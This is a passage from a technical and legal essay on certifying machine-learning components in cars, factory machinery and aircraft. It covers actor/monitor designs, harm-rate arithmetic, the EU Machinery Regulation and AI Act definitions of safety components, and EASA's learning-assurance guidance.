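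ISO recommends giving the monitor a higher ASIL than the actor, because safety mechanisms are generally smaller and less complex than the functions they protect. In the most uneven split, the monitor is rated ASIL D and the actor QM. The actor still has a safety requirement, but ordinary quality management can be enough for developing it. A neural network with no realistic prospect of meeting ASIL D can therefore be the actor that steers the car.

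Aviation takes a similar approach. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers first work out the assurance level that the actor's job would normally require. The components that bound the actor must then meet that level. If the job requires level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet level A. The actor does not have to meet that level, although designers may be able to claim partial credit for assurance work they have already done on it.

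Conventional code can instead drive the car while a neural network watches for pedestrians. If the maker relies on the network to meet the safety requirement, the network is the monitor and should have the higher integrity level. Its developers then have to meet ASIL D despite missing specifications and unreadable weights. The maker could go against the recommendation and assign ASIL D to the driving code and QM to the network, but the driving code would then need the full ASIL D evidence, and having the network would not make that evidence easier to produce. Assigning ASIL B to both is less demanding, but the network still has to meet ASIL B.

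A maker with one neural network and a limited budget has a good reason to use it as the actor, because learning costs less there than in the monitor.

Splitting a function this way makes sense when a simple monitor can catch the dangerous errors. But an integrity level doesn't measure how many dangerous errors a monitor stops, and ISO 26262 expressly excludes nominal performance from its scope. A laser-based monitor could run flawless ASIL D software and still miss a pedestrian the laser doesn't detect. A learned monitor that detected most of those pedestrians might prevent more deaths, but its developers might find it much harder to get credit for that in certification.

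### The harm rate

To compare designs, one needs to know how much harm gets past the monitor and how much the monitor causes. Suppose the actor makes λ dangerous errors per hour, where "dangerous" means that harm will follow unless something prevents it. The monitor fails to stop a fraction q of them, its miss probability. On average, λq errors per hour then cause harm. The monitor also makes f false interventions per hour, each of which causes harm with probability s, so these add fs. The total is

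$$\text{harm rate} = \lambda q + fs$$

q covers everything that can go wrong after the error, so a monitor that detects the pedestrian too late, a switch that sticks and a fallback that skids all count as misses. The formula also gives all harm the same weight, so if false braking mostly causes minor collisions, minor and fatal collisions need separate rates.

Suppose a hypothetical actor makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁴), and the target is 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour. Even if false interventions never hurt anyone, the monitor can miss at most one error in 10,000 (q ≤ 10⁻⁴).

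Shared failures make this much harder. Suppose the monitor has a miss rate of 10⁻⁴ on most errors, but 1% of the actor's errors happen in conditions that blind the monitor too, such as low sun shining into both cameras. Then q is about 10⁻² and the harm rate is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the target. Improving the monitor's performance on the other 99% of errors would barely reduce the harm rate.

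False interventions can also cause more harm than the target allows. If one occurs every 100 hours (f = 10⁻²) and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm (s = 10⁻⁵), they cause harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target, even if the monitor never misses anything.

| Invented case, with λ = 10⁻⁴ | q | fs per hour | Harm rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
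| Good monitor, harmless false interventions | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Good monitor, but 1% of errors blind both parts | about 10⁻² | 0 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Good monitor, harmful false interventions | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | about 10⁻⁷ |

A monitor is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes, which means λ(1 − q) has to exceed fs. The monitor in the last case easily meets this condition because it cuts the harm rate from 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻⁷. But false interventions matter more as learned actors get better. If developers improved the actor until it made fewer than about 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per hour, the same monitor would cause more harm than it prevented.

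### Proving that healthy parts agree

Making the monitor more tolerant reduces false interventions, but it usually also means missing more errors. Mehmed and colleagues look for a way around this trade-off. In their commander/monitor design, many false interventions happen because the monitor is simpler and its perception is less precise. It might, for example, draw a larger box around a parked van than the commander does. If the commander plans a safe path that clips the corner of the monitor's box, the monitor blocks the path. If the car then brakes suddenly, the vehicle behind may run into it.

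The solution is to send the monitor's free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that is free on both maps. The path past the van now stays clear of the larger box, so the checker accepts it. If the monitor wrongly reports too much free space, the commander still has its own map, and merging the two cannot add any free space to it. The ride may be less comfortable, because the car may have to change lanes to avoid a box that is bigger than the van.

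The researchers modelled this design and used k-induction to prove that it removes such false interventions. They first showed that a property holds in every state the system can reach in its first k − 1 steps. They then showed that any k consecutive states with the property are always followed by another state that has it, so the property holds forever. An expert built the model in less than a month, and checking it on a laptop took only seconds.

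The proof shows that a working commander's planned trajectory goes through unless the monitor is faulty. This guarantee is useful but narrower than "no false interventions", because a monitor that reports a pedestrian who isn't there counts as faulty in the model, and the car can still brake or swerve in response. The model also assumes that at most one of the commander, the monitor's perception and the checker fails at a time, and that two working parts can always find a path that suits both. The study does not cover missed dangers. In terms of the formula, the design removes the part of f that comes from disagreement between healthy components, but the proof does not address q.

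### How much testing the split saves

Splitting the function appears to greatly reduce the testing needed. To support a miss probability of q with 95% confidence, testers need n representative errors with no miss, where (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That means n ≈ 3/q, or about 30,000 errors for q = 10⁻⁴. They also need about 30,000 hours without a dangerous error to support a rate of λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour. Directly demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole system would take about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, the same impractical figure as for SIL 4.

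However, an actor that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours takes 3 × 10⁸ hours to make 30,000 errors, so waiting for them on the road would save no test time. Testing is shorter only if errors can be obtained faster, for instance by running simulations, deliberately corrupting the actor's output, or collecting errors from earlier, worse versions of the model.

Those errors have to resemble the ones the actor will make in use. If the simulator never produces the low sun that blinds both cameras, the monitor can pass all 30,000 tests and still miss 1% of errors on the road. Retraining the actor can cause the same problem, because the new model makes different errors. The easy upgrades that ASTM advertises are therefore safer with a Simplex-style check, whose guarantee holds for any action the actor might choose, than with a monitor justified by tests against the old actor's errors.

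Another advantage of a conventional monitor is that engineers can prove its code applies the envelope correctly, so they need tests mainly for the sensors and the assumptions. This only helps if there is an envelope to apply.

### Writing down the envelope

Some envelopes are easy to define. A cargo drone must stay inside a boundary on a map, and a factory robot must be able to stop before it reaches anything. An envelope for driving in traffic is harder to define, because whether a manoeuvre is safe depends on what other people are about to do.

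Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, propose a general definition. A driving situation is acceptable if

$$\hat{R}(m,\Delta t) < R_{\max}$$

where m is what the car has observed of its surroundings and R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds. This covers cases such as moving into a lane where another vehicle is approaching. But it shifts the difficulty into the risk estimate, which has to predict the other vehicle's behaviour, and somebody still has to choose the limit. The researchers themselves describe the difficulty of formulating such constraints as a key takeaway of their work. They expect it to be easier where the operator controls the driving environment well, since many dangerous traffic situations then become unlikely or disappear.

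Making the envelope very cautious instead would force the car to crawl through every town. The Bureau of Indian Standards report warns that overly simple limits can make an AI system behave like the limiter itself, which removes the benefit of having the AI. It suggests using methods from control theory to calculate less restrictive limits for moving systems. Those methods need a mathematical model of how the system moves, which engineers have for a car's brakes but not for a child chasing a ball.

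### Independent perception

A monitor also has to determine where the car is relative to the envelope. Suppose engineers write the braking rule in a few lines of verified code, but the code gets its obstacle distances from the neural network that also guides the driving. If the network misses a pedestrian, the planner drives on and the braking rule doesn't trigger, even though it works as specified. If half of the actor's dangerous errors begin with an object that the network failed to detect, q is at least 0.5, however good the braking code is.

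In my view, the architecture's most serious weakness on public roads is that a simple, nominally conventional monitor can still depend on machine learning for all its information about the road.

F3269 addresses part of the problem by requiring the input manager to validate untrusted data before they reach the monitor, for example by checking independent measurements against known models of behaviour. Such a check could catch the error when a pedestrian vanishes between one image and the next, but it is much less likely to do so when the network never detected the pedestrian, unless another sensor did.

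Törngren and colleagues therefore want the supervisor to have its own sensors, perhaps developed from those in today's emergency braking systems. They note that General Motors and Waymo both reported using independent collision avoidance systems. Yet they do not assume that a simpler supervisor will detect what the main system misses. More defensive perception might help with some of the supervisor's limitations, but it may also produce false alarms that create new dangers.

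A second neural network could also watch the road. To reduce shared failures, the Bureau of Indian Standards report suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. These steps are sensible, but their effect is hard to measure. In the worked example, the maker would have to show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the actor's errors. Training the two networks on different images is not evidence of that.

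Other monitors check the network itself. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes several that look for indirect signs of trouble because they have no specification to check against. One records which of the network's units switch on for the training images and rejects any decision that comes with a new pattern. Because this monitor detects unfamiliarity rather than error, it can fail to flag a missed pedestrian on a familiar-looking street, and it can intervene needlessly when the network reads a strange image correctly.

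### A fallback that is safe

When the monitor intervenes, the fallback has to work. If switching off is not enough to prevent the danger, ISO requires the maker to show that the independent parts that take over will be adequately available. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, points out that a car can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than an aircraft, so automotive designs need to tolerate only single faults. But the automated driving system must still work long enough after a fault to hand over to a human or bring the car to safety.

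Stopping is not always safe either. Törngren and colleagues give the examples of a tunnel and the left lane of a motorway, where a stationary car may be in more danger than a moving one. Their supervisor therefore has to be able to pull over to the side of the road as well as make an emergency stop. To pull over, it must find the edge of the road, check for vehicles in the lanes between and plan a path, so the fallback starts to need the kind of perception the designers were trying not to rely on. It needs this perception only for a short, simple manoeuvre, which helps, but other traffic is still moving at full speed.

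F3269 also allows a human to act as the recovery function. In that case q includes the chance that the person fails to notice the handover or reacts too late.

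## European laws triggered by a component's protective purpose

Under the engineering standards, a learned monitor costs more to certify because the safety case relies on it. Two European laws, one on machinery and one on artificial intelligence in general, add duties simply because the component is there to protect people.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 to factory robots, presses, saws and many other machines. It has two lists of products that face stricter assessment rules. If a product is on neither list, the maker may assess whether it meets the law and sign a declaration without outside review. Part B lists 19 categories, including circular saws and devices that detect people. Makers of these products may also assess them alone, but only if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards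 the Commission has recognised as a way to meet the law. Part A lists six categories that always require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state.

Four of the six categories in Part A are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth is machines with such systems built in, though only the built-in system needs assessment by a notified body.

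The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. According to its preamble, self-evolving safety systems belong in Part A because they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. Part A covers only networks that protect people, even though a network that moves the machine can have the same characteristics.

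### A learned planner and a learned person detector

Suppose a robot arm loads parts in a factory where workers sometimes come close. In one design, a neural network plans the arm's movements, and a conventional light curtain stops the arm when somebody breaks one of its beams. The network performs no safety function, and robot arms are on neither list, so the maker may assess the robot without a notified body.

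In another design, conventional code plans the arm's movements, while a neural network monitors camera images and stops the arm when a person comes near. Because this network's purpose is to protect people, the maker must have a notified body assess it if it counts as self-evolving.

The planner may well be the larger and less predictable of the two networks. It still has to meet general safety requirements. For example, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. But the maker can satisfy that requirement with a conventional limit on the arm's reach and do the assessment in-house. This changes if the maker removes the light curtain and relies on the planner to keep the arm away from people, because the planner then performs a safety function.

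The light curtain is in Part B because of its protective purpose, so it faces stricter rules than the robot arm it guards, even without machine learning. Protective devices that use machine learning face still stricter rules.

The maker could also keep the light curtain and add the learned detector as an extra, to slow the arm before anyone reaches the beams. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the detector could stay outside the safety function if the curtain alone made the risk acceptable. The Machinery Regulation has no explicit exception of this kind. The detector is meant to reduce a risk, and its failure increases that risk. On a literal reading, a self-evolving detector therefore needs assessment by a notified body even though the safety case doesn't rely on it. The maker would spend less by leaving the detector out.

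It is easier for a robot maker to buy a detector than to develop one. If a notified body has already assessed a supplier's learned safety component, the robot maker does not need a new assessment just to build it into a robot. The supplier can spread the cost of the assessment over many customers, whereas a company that develops its own detector has to pay all of it.

So far the rule may affect few products. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies said that AI-based safety systems did not seem to be used in many machines, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). The regulation did not yet apply, so the remark is weak evidence about its effects.

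### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning after installation clearly qualifies, but most learned detectors stop learning before they are installed, so it is unclear whether the term covers them.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that frozen models qualify too, because a trained network can respond to patterns it has never seen, an ability that evolved during training even if the parameters no longer change. Intertek sells compliance services for both machinery and AI, so it has a commercial interest in this broad reading. The law firm Gowling WLG also takes a broad view, writing that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body.

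The regulation's wording better fits a narrower reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French technical guide from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the regulation would hardly need both terms. The regulation also requires makers to assess hazards that may arise during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. Intertek's argument shows at most that a frozen model's behaviour evolved before it was frozen, not that it still evolves.

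The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that programmers wrote only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen detector meets the first condition, since it cannot learn in use. It doesn't fit the second very well, because nobody programmed it, in the ordinary sense, to recognise people.

The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule. A frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning, and depends just as much on its training data. DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of Germany's statutory accident insurers, points out that classical methods cannot rigorously prove AI systems safe, partly because tiny changes in conditions can greatly alter their decisions. The narrow reading would also leave the new categories almost empty. The regulation forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could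 lead to a hazard. It would be hard to show that a person detector that keeps learning on the factory floor would never make such a change.

The practical difference depends on how the maker obtains the detector.

| Design | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner behind a conventional light curtain | Maker may assess the robot alone | Same |
| Frozen person detector sold as a separate product | Notified body | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements |
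| Frozen person detector that the robot maker develops and builds in | Notified body for the detector | Maker may assess the robot alone |

The dispute may not matter much at first for a detector sold separately, because the detector is on the Part B list anyway and self-assessment requires standards that may not exist in time. When an industry representative asked whether makers could be exempted if their standards were late, the European Commission replied that the law did not allow it. A year later, participants were still worried that existing standards only partly covered the new requirements, especially for AI, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

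The dispute matters most for a detector that the robot maker develops in-house. On the narrow reading, nobody outside the company has to examine it, even though it may be the only safeguard protecting a worker from a moving arm. That would be a strange result for frozen models, which are the common kind, because the stated aim in the preamble is to cover safety systems whether or not they are sold separately.

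Official guidance has been slow. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the Commission's guide. The subgroup leader had to write a base text for the others to comment on. By November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters, on cybersecurity, vibration, seat restraints and power lines, but the editorial group had not fully approved the AI chapter, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means, and it may take years before somebody brings a suitable case.

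### The AI Act's two tests

The AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors and sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can qualify as high-risk by being a safety component of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of "safety component" in July 2026.

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system is a safety component if it passes either of two tests.

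- **Purpose:** it fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- **Failure:** its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

A protective purpose is therefore enough to make something a safety component under the AI Act, without proof that its failure would hurt anyone. An acting component, such as a controller, normally has no protective purpose, so it qualifies only if its failure would be dangerous. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower. It requires both a safety function and a dangerous failure, and the machine must also be able to work without the component. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the AI Act's definition as independent of those in other laws.

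The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. For example, a model that decides which lift to send to which floor would be excluded if its failure could only make people wait. Paragraph 1b reverses the exclusion if a system's failure would endanger health and safety, regardless of how the maker describes the system. Unlike the definition, paragraph 1b does not mention property, so a kiln optimiser that could ruin the kiln but not hurt anyone seems to remain excluded.

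The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two conditions that must both hold for an AI system to be high-risk. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must be subject to third-party assessment under its own sector's law, so being a safety component is not enough by itself. Under new paragraph 1c, third-party assessment required only because of radio interference, for instance, does not count if the interference doesn't affect health and safety.

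This second condition is less strict than it sounds. Some product laws let makers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, and the 2026 amendment confirms that they can still do so when the product has a high-risk AI component. But they must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If these are not available, the option is of little use.

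The AI Act can also treat safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk because of how people use them, through a separate route that does not depend on product assessment. This route covers road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A recital in the original Act describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitoring and fire alarm control in cloud computing centres.

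On that description, a learned model that monitors the pressure in a water main is a safety component, but a learned controller that runs the pumps is not, because the water supply needs it to function. This clearly favors learned controllers over learned monitors, but the amendment probably removes that preference. Paragraph 1b covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a recital cannot override an article. If a fault in the pump controller could burst a main and injure someone, the controller is probably a safety component too.

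### Three models on a steam boiler

EU law requires third-party assessment of the more dangerous types of pressure equipment. Suppose a steam boiler in a chemical plant belongs to one of these types.

The plant installs a learned optimiser that adjusts the burner and water supply to save fuel. If its mistakes can only waste fuel, paragraph 1a excludes it. If they could overheat the boiler or let it run dry, its classification depends on whether "failure would endanger" takes other protection into account. Boilers normally have a safety valve and a conventional low-water cut-off, but the articles do not specify whether to judge the optimiser's failure with these in place. If these protections count, the optimiser is not high-risk, and the AI Act encourages the same arrangement as the engineering standards, with a learned actor under a conventional monitor. If they don't count, the optimiser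 is high-risk however reliable they are. The first reading fits "would endanger" slightly better, because a mistake endangers nobody if the valve and cut-off reliably deal with it.

A learned alarm warns the operator when sensor readings suggest that a tube is about to burst. Its purpose is to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component, even though the operator makes the decision and the safety valve remains in place. Pai's taxiway alert received a light rating because the pilots were the primary barrier, but the AI Act's classification does not become lighter when a person makes the decision.

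The maker of the alarm might argue that it is only "user assistance", but paragraph 1a places user assistance outside the safety function only for non-safety aspects. The recital that explains the amendment omits this limit, which gives the argument some support, though the article prevails over the recital.

The maker would do better to change the stated purpose, which the provider determines. If the same model were sold as a way to reduce unplanned shutdowns, it would no longer have a protective purpose and would qualify only if its failure endangered someone. A missed warning might leave the boiler no more dangerous than it was without the model, unless the plant's operators have cut back on inspections because they trust the model. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers who advise machine makers, recommend classifying a system early when it falls on the border between assistance and safety-critical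 control.

The plant could also use a second network to monitor the optimiser and block commands that look unusual. The definition covers this because it includes safety functions for "that product or AI system". If the second network is there to prevent accidents, it is a high-risk system, since the boiler needs third-party assessment. The optimiser might not be high-risk, if the valve and the cut-off count. In that case, adding the monitor would give the maker a high-risk AI system it would not otherwise have. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the optimiser's commands with fixed limits would normally not be an AI system, so they would avoid the problem.

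This difference might disappear if the two networks count as one system. According to Gowling WLG, connected AI systems may count as a single system under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and dividing a system into modules does not avoid high-risk status. The optimiser could then become high-risk because of its monitor. However, the draft is not binding and dates from May 2026, before the amendment.

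Whether this route makes a component high-risk also depends on the product it belongs to. A neural network that filters an office chatbot's output might fit the definition of a safety component, but this route would not make it high-risk because no regulated product is involved.

### Moving machinery to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices. For high-risk AI in products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply mainly through the sector's own rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

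The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They are due to apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other regulated products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

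The AI Act's classification rule still applies to machinery, which makes the word "self-evolving" more important. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the machine or the component is subject to third-party assessment. A robot that is otherwise on neither list meets this condition only if its built-in detector is self-evolving. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, an in-house detector that uses one is subject to neither notified-body assessment nor the new AI requirements.

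Supporters of the move want to avoid regulating the same machine twice. The amendment cites overlaps between the two laws and the special nature of the sector, and Ahmadi and Haas describe the result as an end to cumulative obligations. The overlap caused uncertainty in 2025, when Ireland asked the expert group whether a machine with AI would need two different notified bodies and the European Commission had no definite answer.

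*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standards work, describes the move as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. The timing is one reason for concern, because the old arrangement would have applied requirements that are already law, whereas the new one depends on delegated acts that the Commission has yet to write. If those acts are late, a notified body could still examine a self-evolving detector from January 2027, but only against the regulation's more general requirements.

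Safety specialists had raised a more basic objection while both laws were still proposals. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), a German article on machine safety, argues that makers must be able to assess the risks of their products, which would be difficult if they relied on machine learning to keep people away from moving parts. Designers of neural networks often could not explain a system's behaviour satisfactorily even afterwards. Moving the requirements from one law to another does not solve this problem.

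When the expert group discussed protective devices that sense people, the European Trade Union Institute's representative said that workers sometimes had to wear special "detectable" clothing for the devices to work, and he asked which standards would apply to other means of detection. A learned detector might make such clothing unnecessary, but it could also miss some workers, such as those in unusual postures or in protective suits that were rare in the training images. Manufacturers have been more concerned about the length of the lists. At the 2026 meeting, stakeholders argued that if the Commission added categories, it should also consider which ones it could remove.

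The strict treatment of learned safety functions need not be permanent, because the Machinery Regulation lets the Commission move a category from Part A, where third-party assessment is compulsory, to Part B. Reasons for keeping a high-risk category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Better standards and assessment methods would therefore weaken the case for keeping it there.

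### People rely on safeguards

The usual defence of putting the heaviest burden on a protective component is that people behave differently when they have a safeguard, so its failure can leave them in more danger than if it had never existed.

Suppose a factory replaces the locked fence around a robot with a learned person detector. Workers used to enter the area once a week, after switching off the power. Now they walk up to the running robot 20 times a shift and expect it to stop. If the detector misses one approach in 10,000, the robot fails to stop for someone about once every 500 shifts, or roughly every six months in a factory that runs three shifts a day. Even if the robot uses the same planner as before, the workers' trust in the detector creates a new danger.

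A failed safeguard can also be harder to notice. If the planner malfunctions, the robot may drop parts or stand still, and somebody will call an engineer. A detector that no longer recognizes people in dark overalls may seem to work normally until one of them comes close to the robot.

This is a good argument for outside assessment of a detector that replaces a fence. It is weaker for a detector added behind a fence or light curtain, because if workers behave as they did before, its failure leaves them no worse off than without it. Neither law clearly separates the two cases. A rule based on whether workers' safety relies on the detector, rather than on the detector's purpose, could require a notified body to assess the replacement and let the maker assess the added detector itself, with a check that false stops don't cause new hazards.

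Such a rule would be harder to enforce because reliance can grow after the sale. Workers who notice that the arm always slows down for them may start to step over the light curtain's beams, or ask the factory to move the curtain closer. The maker's claim that nobody relies on the detector would then be false, even though it was true when the robot was assessed.

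## Aircraft: assistance first, authority later

Aviation regulators focus more on what would happen if a component failed than on whether it is meant to protect people. The taxiway alert in Pai's example had a light rating because the pilots were already looking for the signs. Regulators would require much more evidence for the same camera and network if the crew depended on them.

For large aeroplanes, engineers classify each failure in the hazard analysis by its worst effect, which determines both its tolerable frequency and the development assurance level (DAL).

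| Failure | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much less safety margin, or a much busier crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly less safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |

The applicant then agrees with the authority on a means of compliance, a way to show that the design meets the rule. For ordinary software this is usually DO-178C. For learned components, the European regulator EASA described an alternative in March 2024 in the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. EASA's concept papers are not binding, but it already applies them to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the normal rules do not cover.

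Issue 2 excludes the most critical uses. EASA will initially limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained without labels to level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience with the new guidance and that some of the hardest objectives still lack an accepted method.

### Credit for a conventional backup

Suppose a network guides an airliner to the runway, and an error could destroy the aircraft. Without other protection, the network would need level A assurance, which EASA will not accept for a network. ARP4754B, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets designers divide the assurance requirement between independent parts. For a catastrophic failure, one part can take level A and the other can drop as low as level C. A network at level C, with an independent monitor and a fallback both at level A, could therefore just fit within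 EASA's limit.

A level C network still needs a full set of assurance evidence. The car rule is less strict because it lets the actor drop from ASIL D to ordinary quality management.

EASA also bars designers from reducing the assurance level of any item inside an "AI/ML constituent", its term for the model together with the conventional code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Designers could not, for example, put two networks in one constituent and give each a lower level because the other exists. The most natural reading still allows credit for a separate backup outside the constituent, because designers assign the constituent's own level based on the architecture around it. A stricter reading would rule out the credit altogether, leaving the network in the airliner with no route to approval.

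### Levels of human authority

EASA also grades AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, describes four levels, and the concept paper subdivides Levels 1 to 3. Some of the examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly | A network that sorts sensor data in the background |
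| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Decides | A display that outlines the runway |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Decides | A recommendation to land or go around |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide, under the person's direction | Can check every decision and override every action | A system that continues an automatic landing unless the pilot goes around |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and shares tasks with the person | Follows the situation and can override every action | A virtual co-pilot |
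| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in after an alert | A fleet of drones with one remote supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation | A drone that nobody supervises |

The level describes the most the system can do, and it stays the same throughout a flight. A system that gives advice for ten hours and then lands the aircraft itself is at least Level 2. An applicant who is unsure which level applies has to assume the higher one.

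The scale has no separate level for monitors. A learned collision alarm is Level 1 if it only warns the pilot. If it can take over the controls, it is Level 2 or 3, even if it does so for only a few seconds a year. A learned autopilot is also Level 2 or 3, and adding a conventional monitor does not lower its level, because the scale measures the authority of people, not of other machines. The monitor can reduce the assurance level the autopilot needs, but not the requirements that come with its AI level.

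Those demands require the applicant to assess whether users will lose the skills they need for the job and to provide training to prevent it. EASA expects more of this at Level 2B than at Level 2A. A network therefore faces the fewest demands when it only advises a human and its failure would have minor effects.

Developers do offer AI systems that advise pilots. EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its AI conference in September 2026. One was a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options, and the company stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). This example doesn't show that the rules caused the design, since a small company might start with an advisory product anyway.

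Higher levels may take a long time to arrive. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B in 2050. These dates are second-hand and look more like planning assumptions than limits in the rules.

### Learning assurance

For the model, EASA replaces part of the usual software process with "learning assurance", which is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. EASA draws the process as a W-shaped diagram. The first V covers the data, training and verification of the trained model, and the second covers implementing the model on the aircraft's computer.

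Developers of a network that finds the runway in camera images first describe who will use it, for what, and under which conditions. These conditions, called the operational domain, might include certain airports, daylight, and visibility above some limit. The developers then define a more detailed domain for the network, the operational design domain, with parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The acceptable range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, a runway that is easy to find from one kilometre in haze may be invisible from five.

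The next step is to write requirements for the data, covering where the images came from, how accurate the labels must be, how to protect the files from corruption, and whether the collection represents the whole domain. For a system that will land at snowy airports, the developers need enough images of snowy runways, taken from the right distances and angles. The domain and the data requirements in effect replace the missing specification of what a runway looks like. They make it possible to check that the data includes snow, but not to trace any part of the network to a requirement about snow.

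The developers also need separate images for training, tuning and testing the model. The sets must be strictly independent at higher assurance levels, but EASA may accept some overlap for less critical uses. Overlap can inflate test results, because a network may do well on a runway only because that runway was in its training images.

After training, the developers measure the model's performance on the test images and check that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in its output. They measure performance again once the model is running in its final form, because converting a model to run on smaller hardware can change its outputs.

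EASA wants an estimate of how much worse the model may do in service than in development. For a single test on n independent images, a standard statistical bound is

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where E_test is the error rate on the test images, E_out is the error rate in use, and the bound holds with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 images. A margin of 10⁻⁴ takes about 150 million. A model that makes no mistakes at all in testing needs far fewer, about 30,000 for an error rate of 10⁻⁴. But the images have to be independent, and 10,000 frames from a single landing are nowhere near 10,000 independent tests. The bound also assumes that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as the test set.

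These numbers help explain why EASA stops at level C. The applicant must include a conservative estimate of the model's failure probability in any quantitative safety assessment. As Pai expected, the applicant needs both a disciplined process and a measured failure rate.

### Monitoring the limits of the domain

All this evidence applies only inside the domain. If the camera ices over or the aircraft flies into a sandstorm, the test results are no longer much of a guide to how the network will perform. EASA therefore expects the system to detect inputs outside the domain and to have some way to keep the aircraft safe, such as an alert and a procedure for the crew.

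A few lines of code can check whether the airspeed is in range, but no comparably simple check exists for whether an image resembles the training images. EASA suggests a discriminator designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which for images will often be another learned model. The requirement to monitor a learned actor may therefore lead to the use of a learned monitor. This monitor differs from the checker in a doer/checker design because it is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong answers.

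EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The concept paper therefore has a separate part on mitigating the remaining risk. This mitigation supplements learning assurance, whereas ASTM F3269 offers run-time assurance as an alternative to evidence about the actor.

### From the 2024 guidance to proposed rules

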